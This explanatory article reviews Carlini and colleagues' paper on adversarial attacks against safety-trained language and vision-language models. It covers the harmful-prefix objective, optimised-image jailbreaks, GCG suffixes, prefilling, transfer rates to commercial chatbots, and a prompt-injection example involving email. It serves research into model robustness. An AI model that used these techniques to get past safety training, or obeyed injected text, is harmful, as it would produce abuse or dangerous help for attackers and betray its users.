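# "Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?" by Carlini and coauthors

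## What the paper asks and the ideas it uses

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), by Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, is a research paper on whether language models trained to be harmless stay harmless when someone deliberately searches for the worst possible input. Developers train these models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to be "helpful and harmless", meaning that they should follow ordinary instructions and refuse requests that could cause harm. The researchers tested models that accept images as well as text, and by altering the image they got every such model to produce abusive text. They could not settle the question for models that accept only text. The automated attacks of the time mostly failed on these models, but they also failed on test problems known to have a solution, so their failure was poor evidence of safety.

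Carlini and colleagues use "aligned" in a narrow sense, to mean that a developer has tuned a model to follow instructions helpfully and to refuse or avoid harmful output. The word often has a broader meaning, which concerns whether a very capable system would share human goals at all. They mention that debate briefly and say that if such systems do pose an existential risk, an attack that misaligned one would be "devastating". They call testing aligned models on hostile inputs "adversarial alignment".

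Eleven researchers wrote the paper, most of them then at Google DeepMind and the others at Stanford, the University of Washington and ETH Zurich. They posted it as a preprint on 26 June 2023, published it at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine-learning conference, and posted a revised version on 6 May 2024. The conference's record leaves out Anas Awadalla and Katherine Lee, which is probably why some citations list only nine authors.

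### How a chat model answers, and what safety training changes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Carlini gives an example in *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, the slides of a later talk on this work. "Hello, my name is" leads to "Nicholas", then "and", then "this", until the model produces a token that marks the end.

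A chat works the same way. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a software library that runs such models, the program turns the whole conversation into one token sequence, with control tokens that mark who is speaking. For many models, the last of these tokens marks the start of the model's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

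A base model, trained only on internet text, makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named the president correctly, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attribute the problem to the training objective, since predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

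The method that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used to align GPT-3, the company's base model, became standard. They hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which is a form of instruction tuning. The contractors then ranked alternative answers from the model, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. The language model then wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its effect on harmful text was modest at first, with about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language.

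That project had no separate training for harmlessness, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. To train their own models separately for harmlessness, they invited crowdworkers to provoke the models into toxic language or into helping with plans such as a bank robbery. At each turn the worker saw two replies and marked the more harmful one, and the researchers used those choices to train the model that scored answers. The finished assistants were much less harmful and far harder to provoke than models trained only for helpfulness. But the two aims were in tension. A scoring model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, and the researchers had to mix the two kinds of data.

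So safety training did not ignore hostile users. Its hostile users, however, were people typing into a chat window, while Carlini and colleagues had in mind an optimisation algorithm with access to the model's internals. (Developers have since added further stages. Lambert describes RLHF as one component of a larger process that includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.)

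### Adversarial examples in image classification

An adversarial example is an input that someone has optimised to make a neural network behave in a way its developer did not intend. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who studied networks that sort images into categories. They took an image $x$ that the classifier $f$ labelled correctly, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

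$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $m$ is the number of pixel values, and the second condition keeps the result a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. After such changes, a network classified every photograph in one randomly chosen set as "ostrich".

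Their comparison with random noise bears directly on the later paper because it shows that random changes rarely produce the inputs that break a network, even when a search finds them every time. With noise heavy enough to make the images hardly readable, 51% of handwritten digits were still classified correctly. With optimised changes about one-sixteenth as large, none were.

The usual way to search is to follow the gradient. In training, a program computes how the network's error would change with each of its weights and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker does the same calculation on the input: the weights stay fixed, the pixels move, and the error goes up. "If you can train your model, you can attack your model," as Carlini said in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. The simplest version, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing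 Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the error of a network with weights $\theta$ on image $x$ with true label $y$, and $\epsilon$ limits how much any pixel can change. In one test, this step made a digit classifier misread 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such small changes suffice. Suppose a unit in the network adds up $n$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size $m$. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$. An image has so many pixels that this sum can be large even when no single pixel changes noticeably. They compared classifiers to a "Potemkin village" that works well on natural data but fails on inputs outside it. *On Evaluating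 Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide by Carlini, Athalye and others, likewise treats robustness as a measure of progress separate from accuracy, since an adversary can often reduce a classifier with superhuman accuracy to random guessing. The weakness seems to persist, judging by titles such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### Two kinds of attacker, and a different aim

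Carlini and colleagues had to define who might attack a chatbot and what would count as a successful attack, because a chatbot has no single task. An image classifier's only task is to label images, so a wrong label is clearly a failure.

Carlini and coauthors describe two situations. In the first, a malicious user wants output that the developer has tried to prevent, such as instructions for building a bomb. An input that achieves this is called a jailbreak, and it doesn't need to look innocent because the user wrote it. In the second, the user is honest and a third party is malicious. For example, if an assistant reads and writes someone's email, an outsider could send a message containing text that redirects the assistant, perhaps to forward private correspondence. This is called prompt injection, and the attacker may face tighter limits on what the input can look like.

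The paper's experiments model neither attacker in particular. Carlini and colleagues wanted to measure the worst-case behaviour of aligned models, so any valid input that reached the goal would do. They compare this to testing a self-driving car in the worst possible conditions without believing that anyone is trying to make it crash. Their inputs also need not make sense to a reader, unlike the jailbreaks people were then writing by hand, which worked by persuasion. (One early example had the user pose as a researcher who needed samples of what a model should not say.)

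Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* gives the reasoning behind this choice, which is that if an adversary trying to cause a failure cannot do so, randomness will not either. This is a good argument, but it depends on the adversary being competent, and a weak attack that fails tells us very little. A successful attack proves only that a bad input exists, and the digit experiment shows how different that input can be from one that turns up by accident.

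The attacks posed little practical threat in 2023, as the paper's ethics appendix acknowledges. They were white-box, meaning they needed the model's weights and gradients. Anyone with the weights of an open aligned model could instead use the base model, which was also public and had no safety training to defeat.

### What counts as success

Of all the harms a model might do, the paper's measurements cover one: toxic language, mainly because a program can check for it. Write $\text{Gen}(X)$ for the model's answer to an input $X$. The attack succeeds if

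$$\text{isToxic}(\text{Gen}(X)) = \text{true}$$

A model that picks its tokens with some randomness can give different answers to the same input, so the condition becomes that the probability of a toxic answer exceeds some threshold $\varepsilon$. The experiments avoid the need for a threshold by having the model always pick its most probable token.

The function isToxic is a very crude test that looks for listed words. The attacker chooses a target, such as a curse word, and the attempt counts as a success if that word appears anywhere in the answer. When Carlini and colleagues read a sample of the answers, most were toxic, but in a few cases (fewer than ten) the test was clearly wrong. For example, it counted an attempt as a success when Vicuna, one of the chat models they attacked, swore at the user, added "I'm kidding, of course", explained that it was meant to be polite and asked how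 it could help. It did the same for a reply that opened with abuse and went straight on to say that such language was not appropriate.

This error is harmless in the text experiments, since it can only overstate the attacks' success, and they mostly failed anyway. It matters more for claims that an attack works. The test can also miss harmful answers, because an answer may give dangerous advice without using any listed word. For harms of that sort, the paper relies on printed examples instead of a success rate. Under the formal definition, asking the model to repeat a swear word also counts as an attack if the model does so. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Carlini co-wrote after moving to Anthropic, dismisses such tricks as trivial but concedes that the field has no agreed rule for excluding them. It reports that researchers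 have largely replaced word matching with a second language model acting as judge. But many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even a harmless one, and an attacker may be able to fool the judge.

### The harmful-prefix objective

To search with gradients, the attacker needs a quantity that changes smoothly as the input changes. A test for whether the answer contains a listed word gives only true or false, so the attacker has to optimise a smoother stand-in. Even then, the search takes a lot of computation, because the model writes one token at a time. An answer $S$ of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes (runs of the network from input to output). The attacker would have to generate all 200 tokens, test the result, and trace the gradient back through every pass.

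Carlini and colleagues optimise something simpler. They fix a short harmful string in advance, with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_j$, and look for an input that makes the model begin its answer with exactly that string. The quantity to minimise is the ordinary loss from language-model training:

$$L(X) = -\sum_{i=1}^{j} \log p(t_i \mid X, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

It is small when the model assigns a high probability to each token of the string, given the input and the tokens before it.

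The attacker can compute the probability of the harmful string in one forward pass, because a language model reading a sequence produces next-token probabilities at every position. The attacker writes the string after the prompt, as if the model had already said it, and runs the model over the whole sequence without generating anything. The output at the last token of the prompt gives the probability of the string's first token, $t_1$, the output at $t_1$ gives the probability of $t_2$, and so on. Researchers call this teacher forcing. One backward pass then gives the direction in which to change the input to make the string more likely. With an image, the attacker can shift the pixels in that direction. Text is much harder because a token can't be changed slightly.

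The paper acknowledges that this simplification can miss some attacks, because an attacker may be able to steer a model towards a harmful word over several sentences even if the model doesn't produce it immediately.

If the opening the attacker forces contains a listed word, the attack has already succeeded by the word test, because the full answer contains that word too. Any harm beyond the opening depends on the model continuing as it started, which is roughly what one would expect of a system built to continue text. The samples from the image attacks mostly fit this pattern and include whole letters of abuse to a neighbour, while replies that swear and then apologise are exceptions. Carlini's slides describe an "Affirmative Response Attack" with a milder target, in which the model only has to start with "OK" after a request for an insult. Because "OK" is harmless, this version relies completely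 on the continuation. Rando and colleagues describe openings of this kind as a proxy for the real goal. Failing to force one particular opening does not show that the model is safe, since another route to the same content may exist.

### The chat-format constraint

The attacker does not control everything the model reads. In a chat application the user writes only the user's messages. The application supplies the earlier conversation and the control tokens, including the marker that opens the model's turn. Carlini and colleagues therefore write the full input as three pieces joined end to end, and require that

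$$\text{Gen}(P_{pre} \,\|\, X \,\|\, P_{post})$$

be toxic. $P_{pre}$ is whatever comes before the attacker's text $X$, and $P_{post}$ is whatever comes after it. The attacker can change only $X$.

The second fixed piece, which may be only a marker, makes the attack considerably harder because it occupies the tokens right before the answer, which are the most useful ones to control. An earlier method by Jones and colleagues (2023), which Carlini and colleagues tested, assumed that the attacker controlled those tokens. That assumption is reasonable for a code-completion tool, where the model continues directly from what the user has typed, but not for a chatbot, where the fixed piece always separates the user's text from the answer.

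Some software relaxes this rule. Hugging Face documents a feature called prefilling, in which the caller writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Callers ordinarily use it to get output in a particular format, but it also lets them choose how the answer begins without optimising anything.

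## Attacks through images

Carlini and colleagues found models much easier to attack through images than through text. At the time, the public could not yet give images to GPT-4, and Google had not released Gemini, so the team attacked three smaller open models with similar abilities: Mini GPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. Each is a vision-language model, which takes an image and text and answers in text.

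### From pixels to an answer

A language model first looks up each token in a table that holds a long list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in the vocabulary. The rest of the network works only on embeddings, so to make the model read pictures, a developer has to turn them into embeddings too.

LLaVA feeds a picture to its language model, Vicuna, in two steps. First, a vision encoder, a network already trained to match pictures with captions, turns the picture into lists of numbers that describe what is in it. Then a projection (a single matrix multiplication) converts those lists into embeddings that Vicuna can take as input. Vicuna processes them in sequence with the embeddings of the user's words and computes probabilities for the next token, as it would for text alone. Mini GPT-4 also feeds pictures to Vicuna, but through a different vision encoder and a more elaborate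 connecting network. LLaMA Adapter adds the visual information at the language model's inner layers.

Every operation on this path is differentiable, so a program can calculate how much brightening a pixel slightly would change the embeddings and, in turn, the probability of each possible next token. Carlini and colleagues joined the parts into one program that could trace the gradient from those probabilities back to individual pixels.

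With text, the gradient is useful only as far as the embeddings. An attacker can calculate which way a token's embedding should move to make a harmful answer likelier. But moving it a little gives a list of numbers that belongs to no token, so nobody could type it. Embeddings that come from a picture don't have to match any token. (Stored pixels do come in discrete levels, but the levels are so close together that this hardly matters.)

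The image attack uses the harmful-prefix objective. The loss is again the summed cross-entropy of the tokens in the chosen abusive opening, but the attack changes only the image, not the text of the conversation.

To minimise it, Carlini and colleagues used projected gradient descent, a standard method from research on image classifiers. It takes many small gradient steps on the pixels. If a step takes the image outside set limits, usually a maximum distance from the starting image, the program replaces it with the nearest image within them. This correction is the "projection" in the name and is unrelated to the projection inside LLaVA. Small steps generally work better than one large one, because a gradient is accurate only near the point where the program computed it.

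In these experiments, the distance limit was so large that it effectively did not constrain the search. Each search started from random noise and ended when the attack succeeded or the program reached the maximum number of steps.

### Complete success on small open models

The attack succeeded every time on every model, regardless of the user's text. That text came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations with an assistant.

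| Model | Attack success rate | Mean distortion |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 ± 0.36 |
| Mini GPT-4 (instruction-tuned) | 100% | 2.51 ± 1.45 |
| Mini GPT-4 (RLHF) | 100% | 2.71 ± 2.12 |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 ± 0.17 |

Distortion is the distance between the starting image and the final one, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Carlini and colleagues don't give the image size or the scale of the pixel values, so the numbers are hard to picture. In a common format, with 224 by 224 pixels and three colour values per pixel between 0 and 1, a distortion of 3.91 would mean a typical change of about 1% of the full range, and 0.86 would mean about 0.2%. The searches also stopped at the first success instead of looking for the smallest change that would work. The figures show that hostile images lie close to random ones, but they are only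 a rough guide to which model is weakest.

RLHF seems not to have protected Mini GPT-4. Attacks on the two versions needed distortions of 2.51 and 2.71, and the distortion varied far more within each version than between them.

The paper calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the other models, and its conclusion repeats the figure to show how much small design decisions matter. The table does not support this, since the other models needed only about 3 to 4.5 times as much distortion as LLaVA. The May 2024 revision does not explain the discrepancy, and neither do Carlini's slides, which chart the distortions on an axis that stops at 4.0. One guess is that the figure compares squared distances, which would give a ratio of about 9 or 10 for Mini GPT-4, but about 21 for LLaMA Adapter. LLaVA was still the easiest model to attack, and the paper leaves the reason to future research.

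Carlini and colleagues printed sample conversations, each with an unoptimised image and then an adversarial one, to show what the models wrote after the forced opening. When asked for a vile letter to a neighbour, Mini GPT-4 and LLaVA both wrote a polite complaint about noise with the unoptimised image and abuse with the adversarial one. Given an unoptimised image, Mini GPT-4 refused to explain how to get away with killing the neighbour and suggested crisis helplines. Given an adversarial image, it complied, but its advice was vague and of little use. Carlini and colleagues attributed this to the model's limited ability and warned that a better model might give more dangerous advice.

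The attack's 100% success rate was achieved under very favourable conditions. The attackers had the weights and gradients of small models, could change the image as much as they liked, and counted a success whenever a listed word appeared in the answer. The rate therefore measures control over the first few tokens, and only the handful of samples give evidence about what follows them. Because the attack started from noise, it is also unclear how well it would work for a third party who needs an innocent-looking picture, although the small distortions suggest that a photograph would do.

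Other researchers were attacking models through images at about the same time. Qi and colleagues showed that a single image could get a model to comply with many different harmful requests. Bailey and colleagues optimised images on two models at once, for purposes other than jailbreaking, but could not get them to work on a third model.

### Do the images work on other models?

Outsiders do not have the weights of closed models such as GPT-4, but an attacker can optimise an image on an open model and then try it on a closed one. If the attack works there too, researchers say it transfers. They had good reason to expect this, since adversarial images often transfer between image classifiers, and some text attacks had transferred to commercial chatbots.

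Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested this on more than 40 open models. They optimised each image on many pairs of a harmful request and a helpful answer, so that one image would work for many requests. Claude 3 Opus scored the answers for being both harmful and helpful to the person asking. Every image jailbroke the model it was made for. The search took under 500 steps, and about as long whether or not the language model had safety training, which fits the Mini GPT-4 result.

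The images did not work on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Optimising an image against eight models at once took no more steps than attacking one, and the image worked on all eight, but it had no effect on models outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested transfer where it should be easier, among four models that had started from identical weights and trained on overlapping data. An image made to attack one model raised that model's harmfulness score to about 87.5% and raised the other three models' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Two more passes through the same training data reduced one model's score under attack from about 87.5% to about 40%, compared with roughly 30% without an attack. In another test, an image made for a model trained in one stage had no effect on an otherwise identical model trained in two.

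Schaeffer and colleagues got scores close to the maximum on a new model only by attacking eight others that were very similar to it, and even this failed against the model trained in two stages. Few attackers will have eight near-copies of a commercial model. Schaeffer and colleagues say they tried hard and mostly failed, but they do not claim that such attacks are impossible. This caution is justified, because a stronger attack might succeed.

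*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) suggests that image jailbreaks fail to transfer because an image acts more like a direct disturbance of a model's internal numbers, which differ from one model to the next. Text jailbreaks can transfer, it argues, because models are trained to process text and do so in similar ways. The study supports this with text jailbreaks that transferred within the same suite of models on which image jailbreaks had failed, especially between models built on related language models.

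### UltraBreak

A later attack, UltraBreak, did better. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier images had overfitted, meaning they relied on quirks of the one model used to make them. Requiring the model to produce an exact string of words made this worse, because it ruled out other equally harmful answers. They designed UltraBreak to avoid both problems and needed only one open model to make an image.

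The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded. Each of the first three rows covers a different set of requests and gives the average over five open models that were not used to make the image.

| Target | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, SafeBench | 40.57% | 71.05% |
| Open models, AdvBench | 5.96% | 52.19% |
| Open models, MM-SafetyBench | 35.10% | 58.50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.00% | 38.78% |
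| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 28.00% | 42.00% |
| Claude-3-haiku | 6.00% | 16.00% |
| Average of the three commercial models | 20.00% | 32.26% |

The middle column matters because some models comply with many of these requests without an attack. The gain from the attack is large on the open models but only about 12 percentage points on the three commercial ones, which are all small and cheap. Cui and colleagues also left the most harmful requests out of the commercial test, partly to avoid being blocked by the providers. Two older image attacks averaged 11.48% and 14.59% on the same three commercial models, worse than no attack, which is further evidence that the earlier images did not transfer.

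Some of the gain may come from the wording of the request, which UltraBreak also changes. Cui and colleagues measured the effect of the new wording alone on four of the open models. On AdvBench, it raised the average from about 6% to about 25%, and adding the image raised it to about 58%. For a later version of LLaVA, nearly all of the increase came from the wording, while for the other three models most of it came from the image. There is no such breakdown for the commercial models, so it is unknown how much of the 12-point gain came from the image.

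### Recent commercial models

Success rates reported in the autumn of 2026 are higher, and the models attacked are more capable. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used an open model to help build images, which they tested on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could query these two models but not look inside them. The images succeeded in 41.94% of attempts on GPT-5.6 and 47.05% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17.25% and 19.71% for FigStep, an older method that writes the harmful request into the picture. Neither target was the newest of its kind. OpenAI already had GPT-6, which the researchers used to judge the answers.

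Unlike Cui and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the requests succeed on the two commercial models without an attack. On three small open models, the same requests in plain text succeeded 5% to 6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' averages also count requests for financial advice and legal opinions as prohibited content, alongside requests for malware. Cui and colleagues dropped financial, legal and health advice from one of their tests because success rates on those topics can be misleadingly high. On GPT-5.6, success varied by topic, with the attack working on 59.83% of the financial requests and 20.56% of those about illegal activity. But it also worked on 44.45% of the malware requests, so the milder topics do not account for the whole result.

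Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, ran the missing comparison on a different kind of image. Their hand-designed pictures present the harmful request as readable text or as a scene, and an attacker can make them without gradients. On most of the five models they tested, the bare request rarely worked, and adding an unrelated harmless picture did not help much. The hand-designed pictures worked far more often. So a picture can get a commercial model to misbehave without optimised pixels, and defending against the attack in the 2023 paper would not stop such pictures from working.

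Optimised images seem to transfer more easily when the attacker only wants the model to misidentify what an image shows. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT, Gemini and Claude models describing an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and an altered picture of a pizza in terms of elephants. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that an attack built from pairs of source and target images succeeded 66.7% of the time on average against Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6.

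These attacks are not jailbreaks, since mistaking a panda for a dog breaks no rule and safety training does not teach a model to avoid it. The mistake can still matter for safety if another system relies on the model to identify images. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) tests transferable images on frontier models and reports failures, including some in image moderation, but warns that its success rates may not hold for other models or applications.

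## Attacks through text, and how to tell a weak attack from a robust model

Carlini and colleagues had far less success with text attacks. They tried two published attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on GPT-2, LLaMA and Vicuna. GPT-2 is an older model with no chat or safety training. LLaMA also had no safety training. Vicuna is a version of LLaMA that its developers tuned to answer helpfully and avoid toxic output.

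Both attacks use gradients, but they handle differently the fact that a token can't be changed slightly. GBDA assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary at each position in the text, adjusts those probabilities by gradient descent, and then samples tokens from them. ARCA, by Jones and colleagues, works with actual tokens throughout, changing one position at a time. It uses gradients to estimate which replacements would help, runs the model on a shortlist of them, and keeps the best.

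Each attempt began with a harmless conversation from Open Assistant, cut off after a random number of rounds. The attack tried to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens by altering up to 30 tokens, either before or after the user's question. In both positions, the fixed marker that opens the model's turn came between the altered tokens and the answer. The table gives the attack success rates.

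| Model | ARCA, before the question | GBDA, before | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 12% | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 1% | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 0% | 8% | 1% |

ARCA's results on LLaMA, which has no safety training, suggest that the attack was fragile. It succeeded 61% of the time with the altered tokens after the question, but only 2% with them before the question, a little further from the answer. Its success rate with the tokens after the question fell to 8% on Vicuna, and the paper's introduction describes current alignment techniques as an effective defence against these attacks. But the drop is weaker evidence for safety training if a small change in token position can also stop the attack.

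The attack on Vicuna succeeded in 8% of attempts, although the crude word test also counted a few replies that swore and then took it back. It was unclear whether the other 92% failed because the model was robust to any input or because the attack missed inputs that would have worked.

### A test with known answers

Carlini and colleagues separated these two explanations by giving the attacks problems that they knew had a solution. Carlini had helped to develop the idea in earlier work on evaluating defences. The procedure, with the paper's own example, goes like this:

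1. Take a short piece of text from Wikipedia, such as "Barack".
2. Put every possible token sequence of a given length in front of it, or a random million if there are too many, and record what GPT-2 produces next. After "Barack", that is almost always "Obama".
3. Look for a rare exception. With "The first name [" in front, the model reads "The first name [Barack" and will probably close the bracket. The target is then "]".
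4. Tell the attack the target, but not the sequence that produced it, and see whether it can find any sequence that makes GPT-2 write "]" after "Barack".

The attack passes if it finds any working sequence, even a different one from the brute-force search. If it finds none, the attack is too weak, because the brute-force search has already shown that a working sequence exists. The word "Barack" also stands in for the chat marker, since it is fixed text between the attacker's tokens and the output.

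The researchers chose targets that about one sequence in a million would produce, which still leaves many solutions. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion two-token sequences, and about 2,500 of them should produce a given target. The attacks could use between 2 and 20 tokens, and the results below are averages over eight sets of problems. Because the scores were so low, the researchers also let the attacks use more tokens than the known solution had.

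| Tokens allowed, compared with the known solution | ARCA | GBDA | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 11.1% | 3.1% | 100% |
| 2 times as many | 14.6% | 6.2% | 100% |
| 5 times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10 times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% | 100% |

Brute force scores 100% by construction, because the test contains only problems it had already solved. ARCA failed on almost nine in ten of them, and on more than two-thirds even with ten times the tokens. Random sampling therefore found inputs that the gradient searches missed, whereas with image classifiers a gradient search finds inputs that random noise almost never hits.

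Both attacks largely succeed at the tasks they were designed for, and controlling a model's output from a distance is harder, so Carlini and colleagues do not call the attacks faulty. But they argue that researchers should not treat a text attack as reliable unless it can at least pass this test.

The test used harmless target strings and only one model, GPT-2, because brute force takes a lot of compute. Carlini and colleagues assume that attacks which fail on GPT-2 will also fail on aligned models, which are harder to attack. The test therefore measures how well the attack works, and cannot show whether any input would make Vicuna produce a particular toxic phrase.

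### How much a failed attack proves

A small calculation shows why the pass rate matters. It is an illustration and does not come from the paper. Suppose the odds are even that some input of the allowed length would make a model write a given toxic phrase. Let $d$ be the chance that the attack finds such an input if one exists. If none exists, the attack is certain to fail. After a failure, the probability that the weakness exists is

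$$P(\text{weakness} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.5\,(1-d)}{0.5\,(1-d)+0.5} = \frac{1-d}{2-d}$$

A failed attack is strong evidence that a model is robust only if the attack finds most of the weaknesses that exist. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a weakness. ARCA found 11.1% of weaknesses, and if an attack with that success rate fails, the chance drops to about 47%. If an attack that finds 99% of weaknesses fails, the chance drops to about 1%.

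This assumes that ARCA's pass rate on GPT-2 carries over to weaknesses in an aligned model, and it might not. If aligned models are harder to search, as Carlini and colleagues believe, the true rate is lower and a failure is even weaker evidence. On the other hand, ARCA got GPT-2 to write 84% of the toxic phrases in the earlier experiment, so it finds some weaknesses far more often than it finds one-in-a-million targets. At a rate of 84%, one failure would lower the probability to about 14%. The right rate depends on how rare the inputs that break an aligned model are, which the test doesn't measure. Many failures in a row would be stronger evidence only if they were independent, and an attack that can't work around the chat marker will fail every time for the same reason.

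Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, apply similar reasoning to the problem of recovering a model's input from its output. Their search finds 90% of random four-token inputs within a set amount of computation. If it finds nothing, they conclude with 90% confidence that no four-token input produced the output. That is about right for someone who began with even odds, but someone who began 90% sure that such an input existed should still put the chance at about 47%. They also acknowledge that a failed search is "ambiguous", because the input may not exist, may have another length or may have been missed.

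### The conjecture

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might make an aligned model produce harmful output. They cited as "strong evidence" that their image attacks had succeeded against the language models inside vision-language systems, and that existing text attacks failed to find adversarial prompts that were known to exist.

Successful attacks through images don't show that a model can be attacked through text. An image's embeddings need not match any token, so a model could behave badly on some of them and still behave well on every text anyone could type. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found it "relatively trivial" to attack a model by optimising embeddings directly, but they note that the resulting embeddings usually don't correspond to any text.

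Because existing attacks are weak, their failure is not good evidence that the models are robust, but it is not evidence that the models are vulnerable either. The handwritten jailbreaks of the time are better evidence of vulnerability, although the paper does not list them as such. People had already used them to get past ChatGPT's safety training, so text inputs that cause harmful output clearly existed for at least some aligned models. Nobody had yet shown that a program could find such inputs reliably.

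### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, showed this in July 2023, a month after "Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?" appeared. Their attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request and optimises only the suffix.

GCG uses the loss from the harmful-prefix objective, but it replaces the toxic target phrase with an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it, such as "Sure, here is" followed by whatever the user asked for. The model then generates the harmful content itself. The target repeats the request because a target of only "Sure" might lead the search to a suffix that changes the subject, and the model would then agree to do something harmless.

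To choose tokens, the program represents each position in the suffix as a list with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. It then calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers. Write $g_{i,v}$ for the entry for token $v$ at position $i$. Replacing the current token $x_i$ with $v$ should change the loss by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx g_{i,v} - g_{i,x_i}$$

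The estimate is poor because replacing a whole token is a large change, so GCG uses it only to shortlist replacements for each position. It then randomly samples single replacements from the shortlists, runs the model on each, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss, and repeats the process.

None of this was very new, since AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, does nearly the same thing. At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there, while GCG searches all positions at once for about the same amount of computation.

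Zou and colleagues compared four attacks on Vicuna and on Llama 2 Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta. In one task, the model had to write an exact harmful string (16 tokens on average). In the other, it had to make a reasonable attempt to comply with a harmful request. The table shows successes out of 100.

| Attack | Vicuna, exact string | Vicuna, request | Llama 2, exact string | Llama 2, request |
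|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PEZ | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 3 | 45 |
| GCG | 88 | 99 | 57 | 56 |

GCG was clearly better at finding prompts that produced exact strings, but AutoPrompt did almost as well on harmful requests to Vicuna, with 95 successes to GCG's 99. A three-year-old method could therefore break Vicuna when the goal was to make it agree to a request rather than output a particular string. Carlini and colleagues had not tried AutoPrompt, and a good part of the apparent robustness in their results may have come from their choice of attack and target. Zou and colleagues did not test ARCA, so neither paper compares its strongest attack with the other's on the same task.

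Two later findings make the scores look a little less impressive. Getting a language model to write an exact string can be easier than it sounds, because models tend to continue repetition. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, found that a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 28% of the harmful strings when the prompt was just the string repeated, without any search. GCG's results also vary widely between research teams. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published success rates from 23.7% to 88% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and suggests that randomness in the search is a likely cause.

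### Transfer to commercial chatbots

GCG needs a model's weights, but Zou and colleagues found that the suffixes it produces often worked on models whose weights they did not have. They optimised each suffix on several open models and 25 harmful requests at once, then tried it on 388 other requests. In the last column below, an attack counts as a success if any of several suffixes worked.

| Model | Request alone | Best single suffix | Any suffix |
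|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

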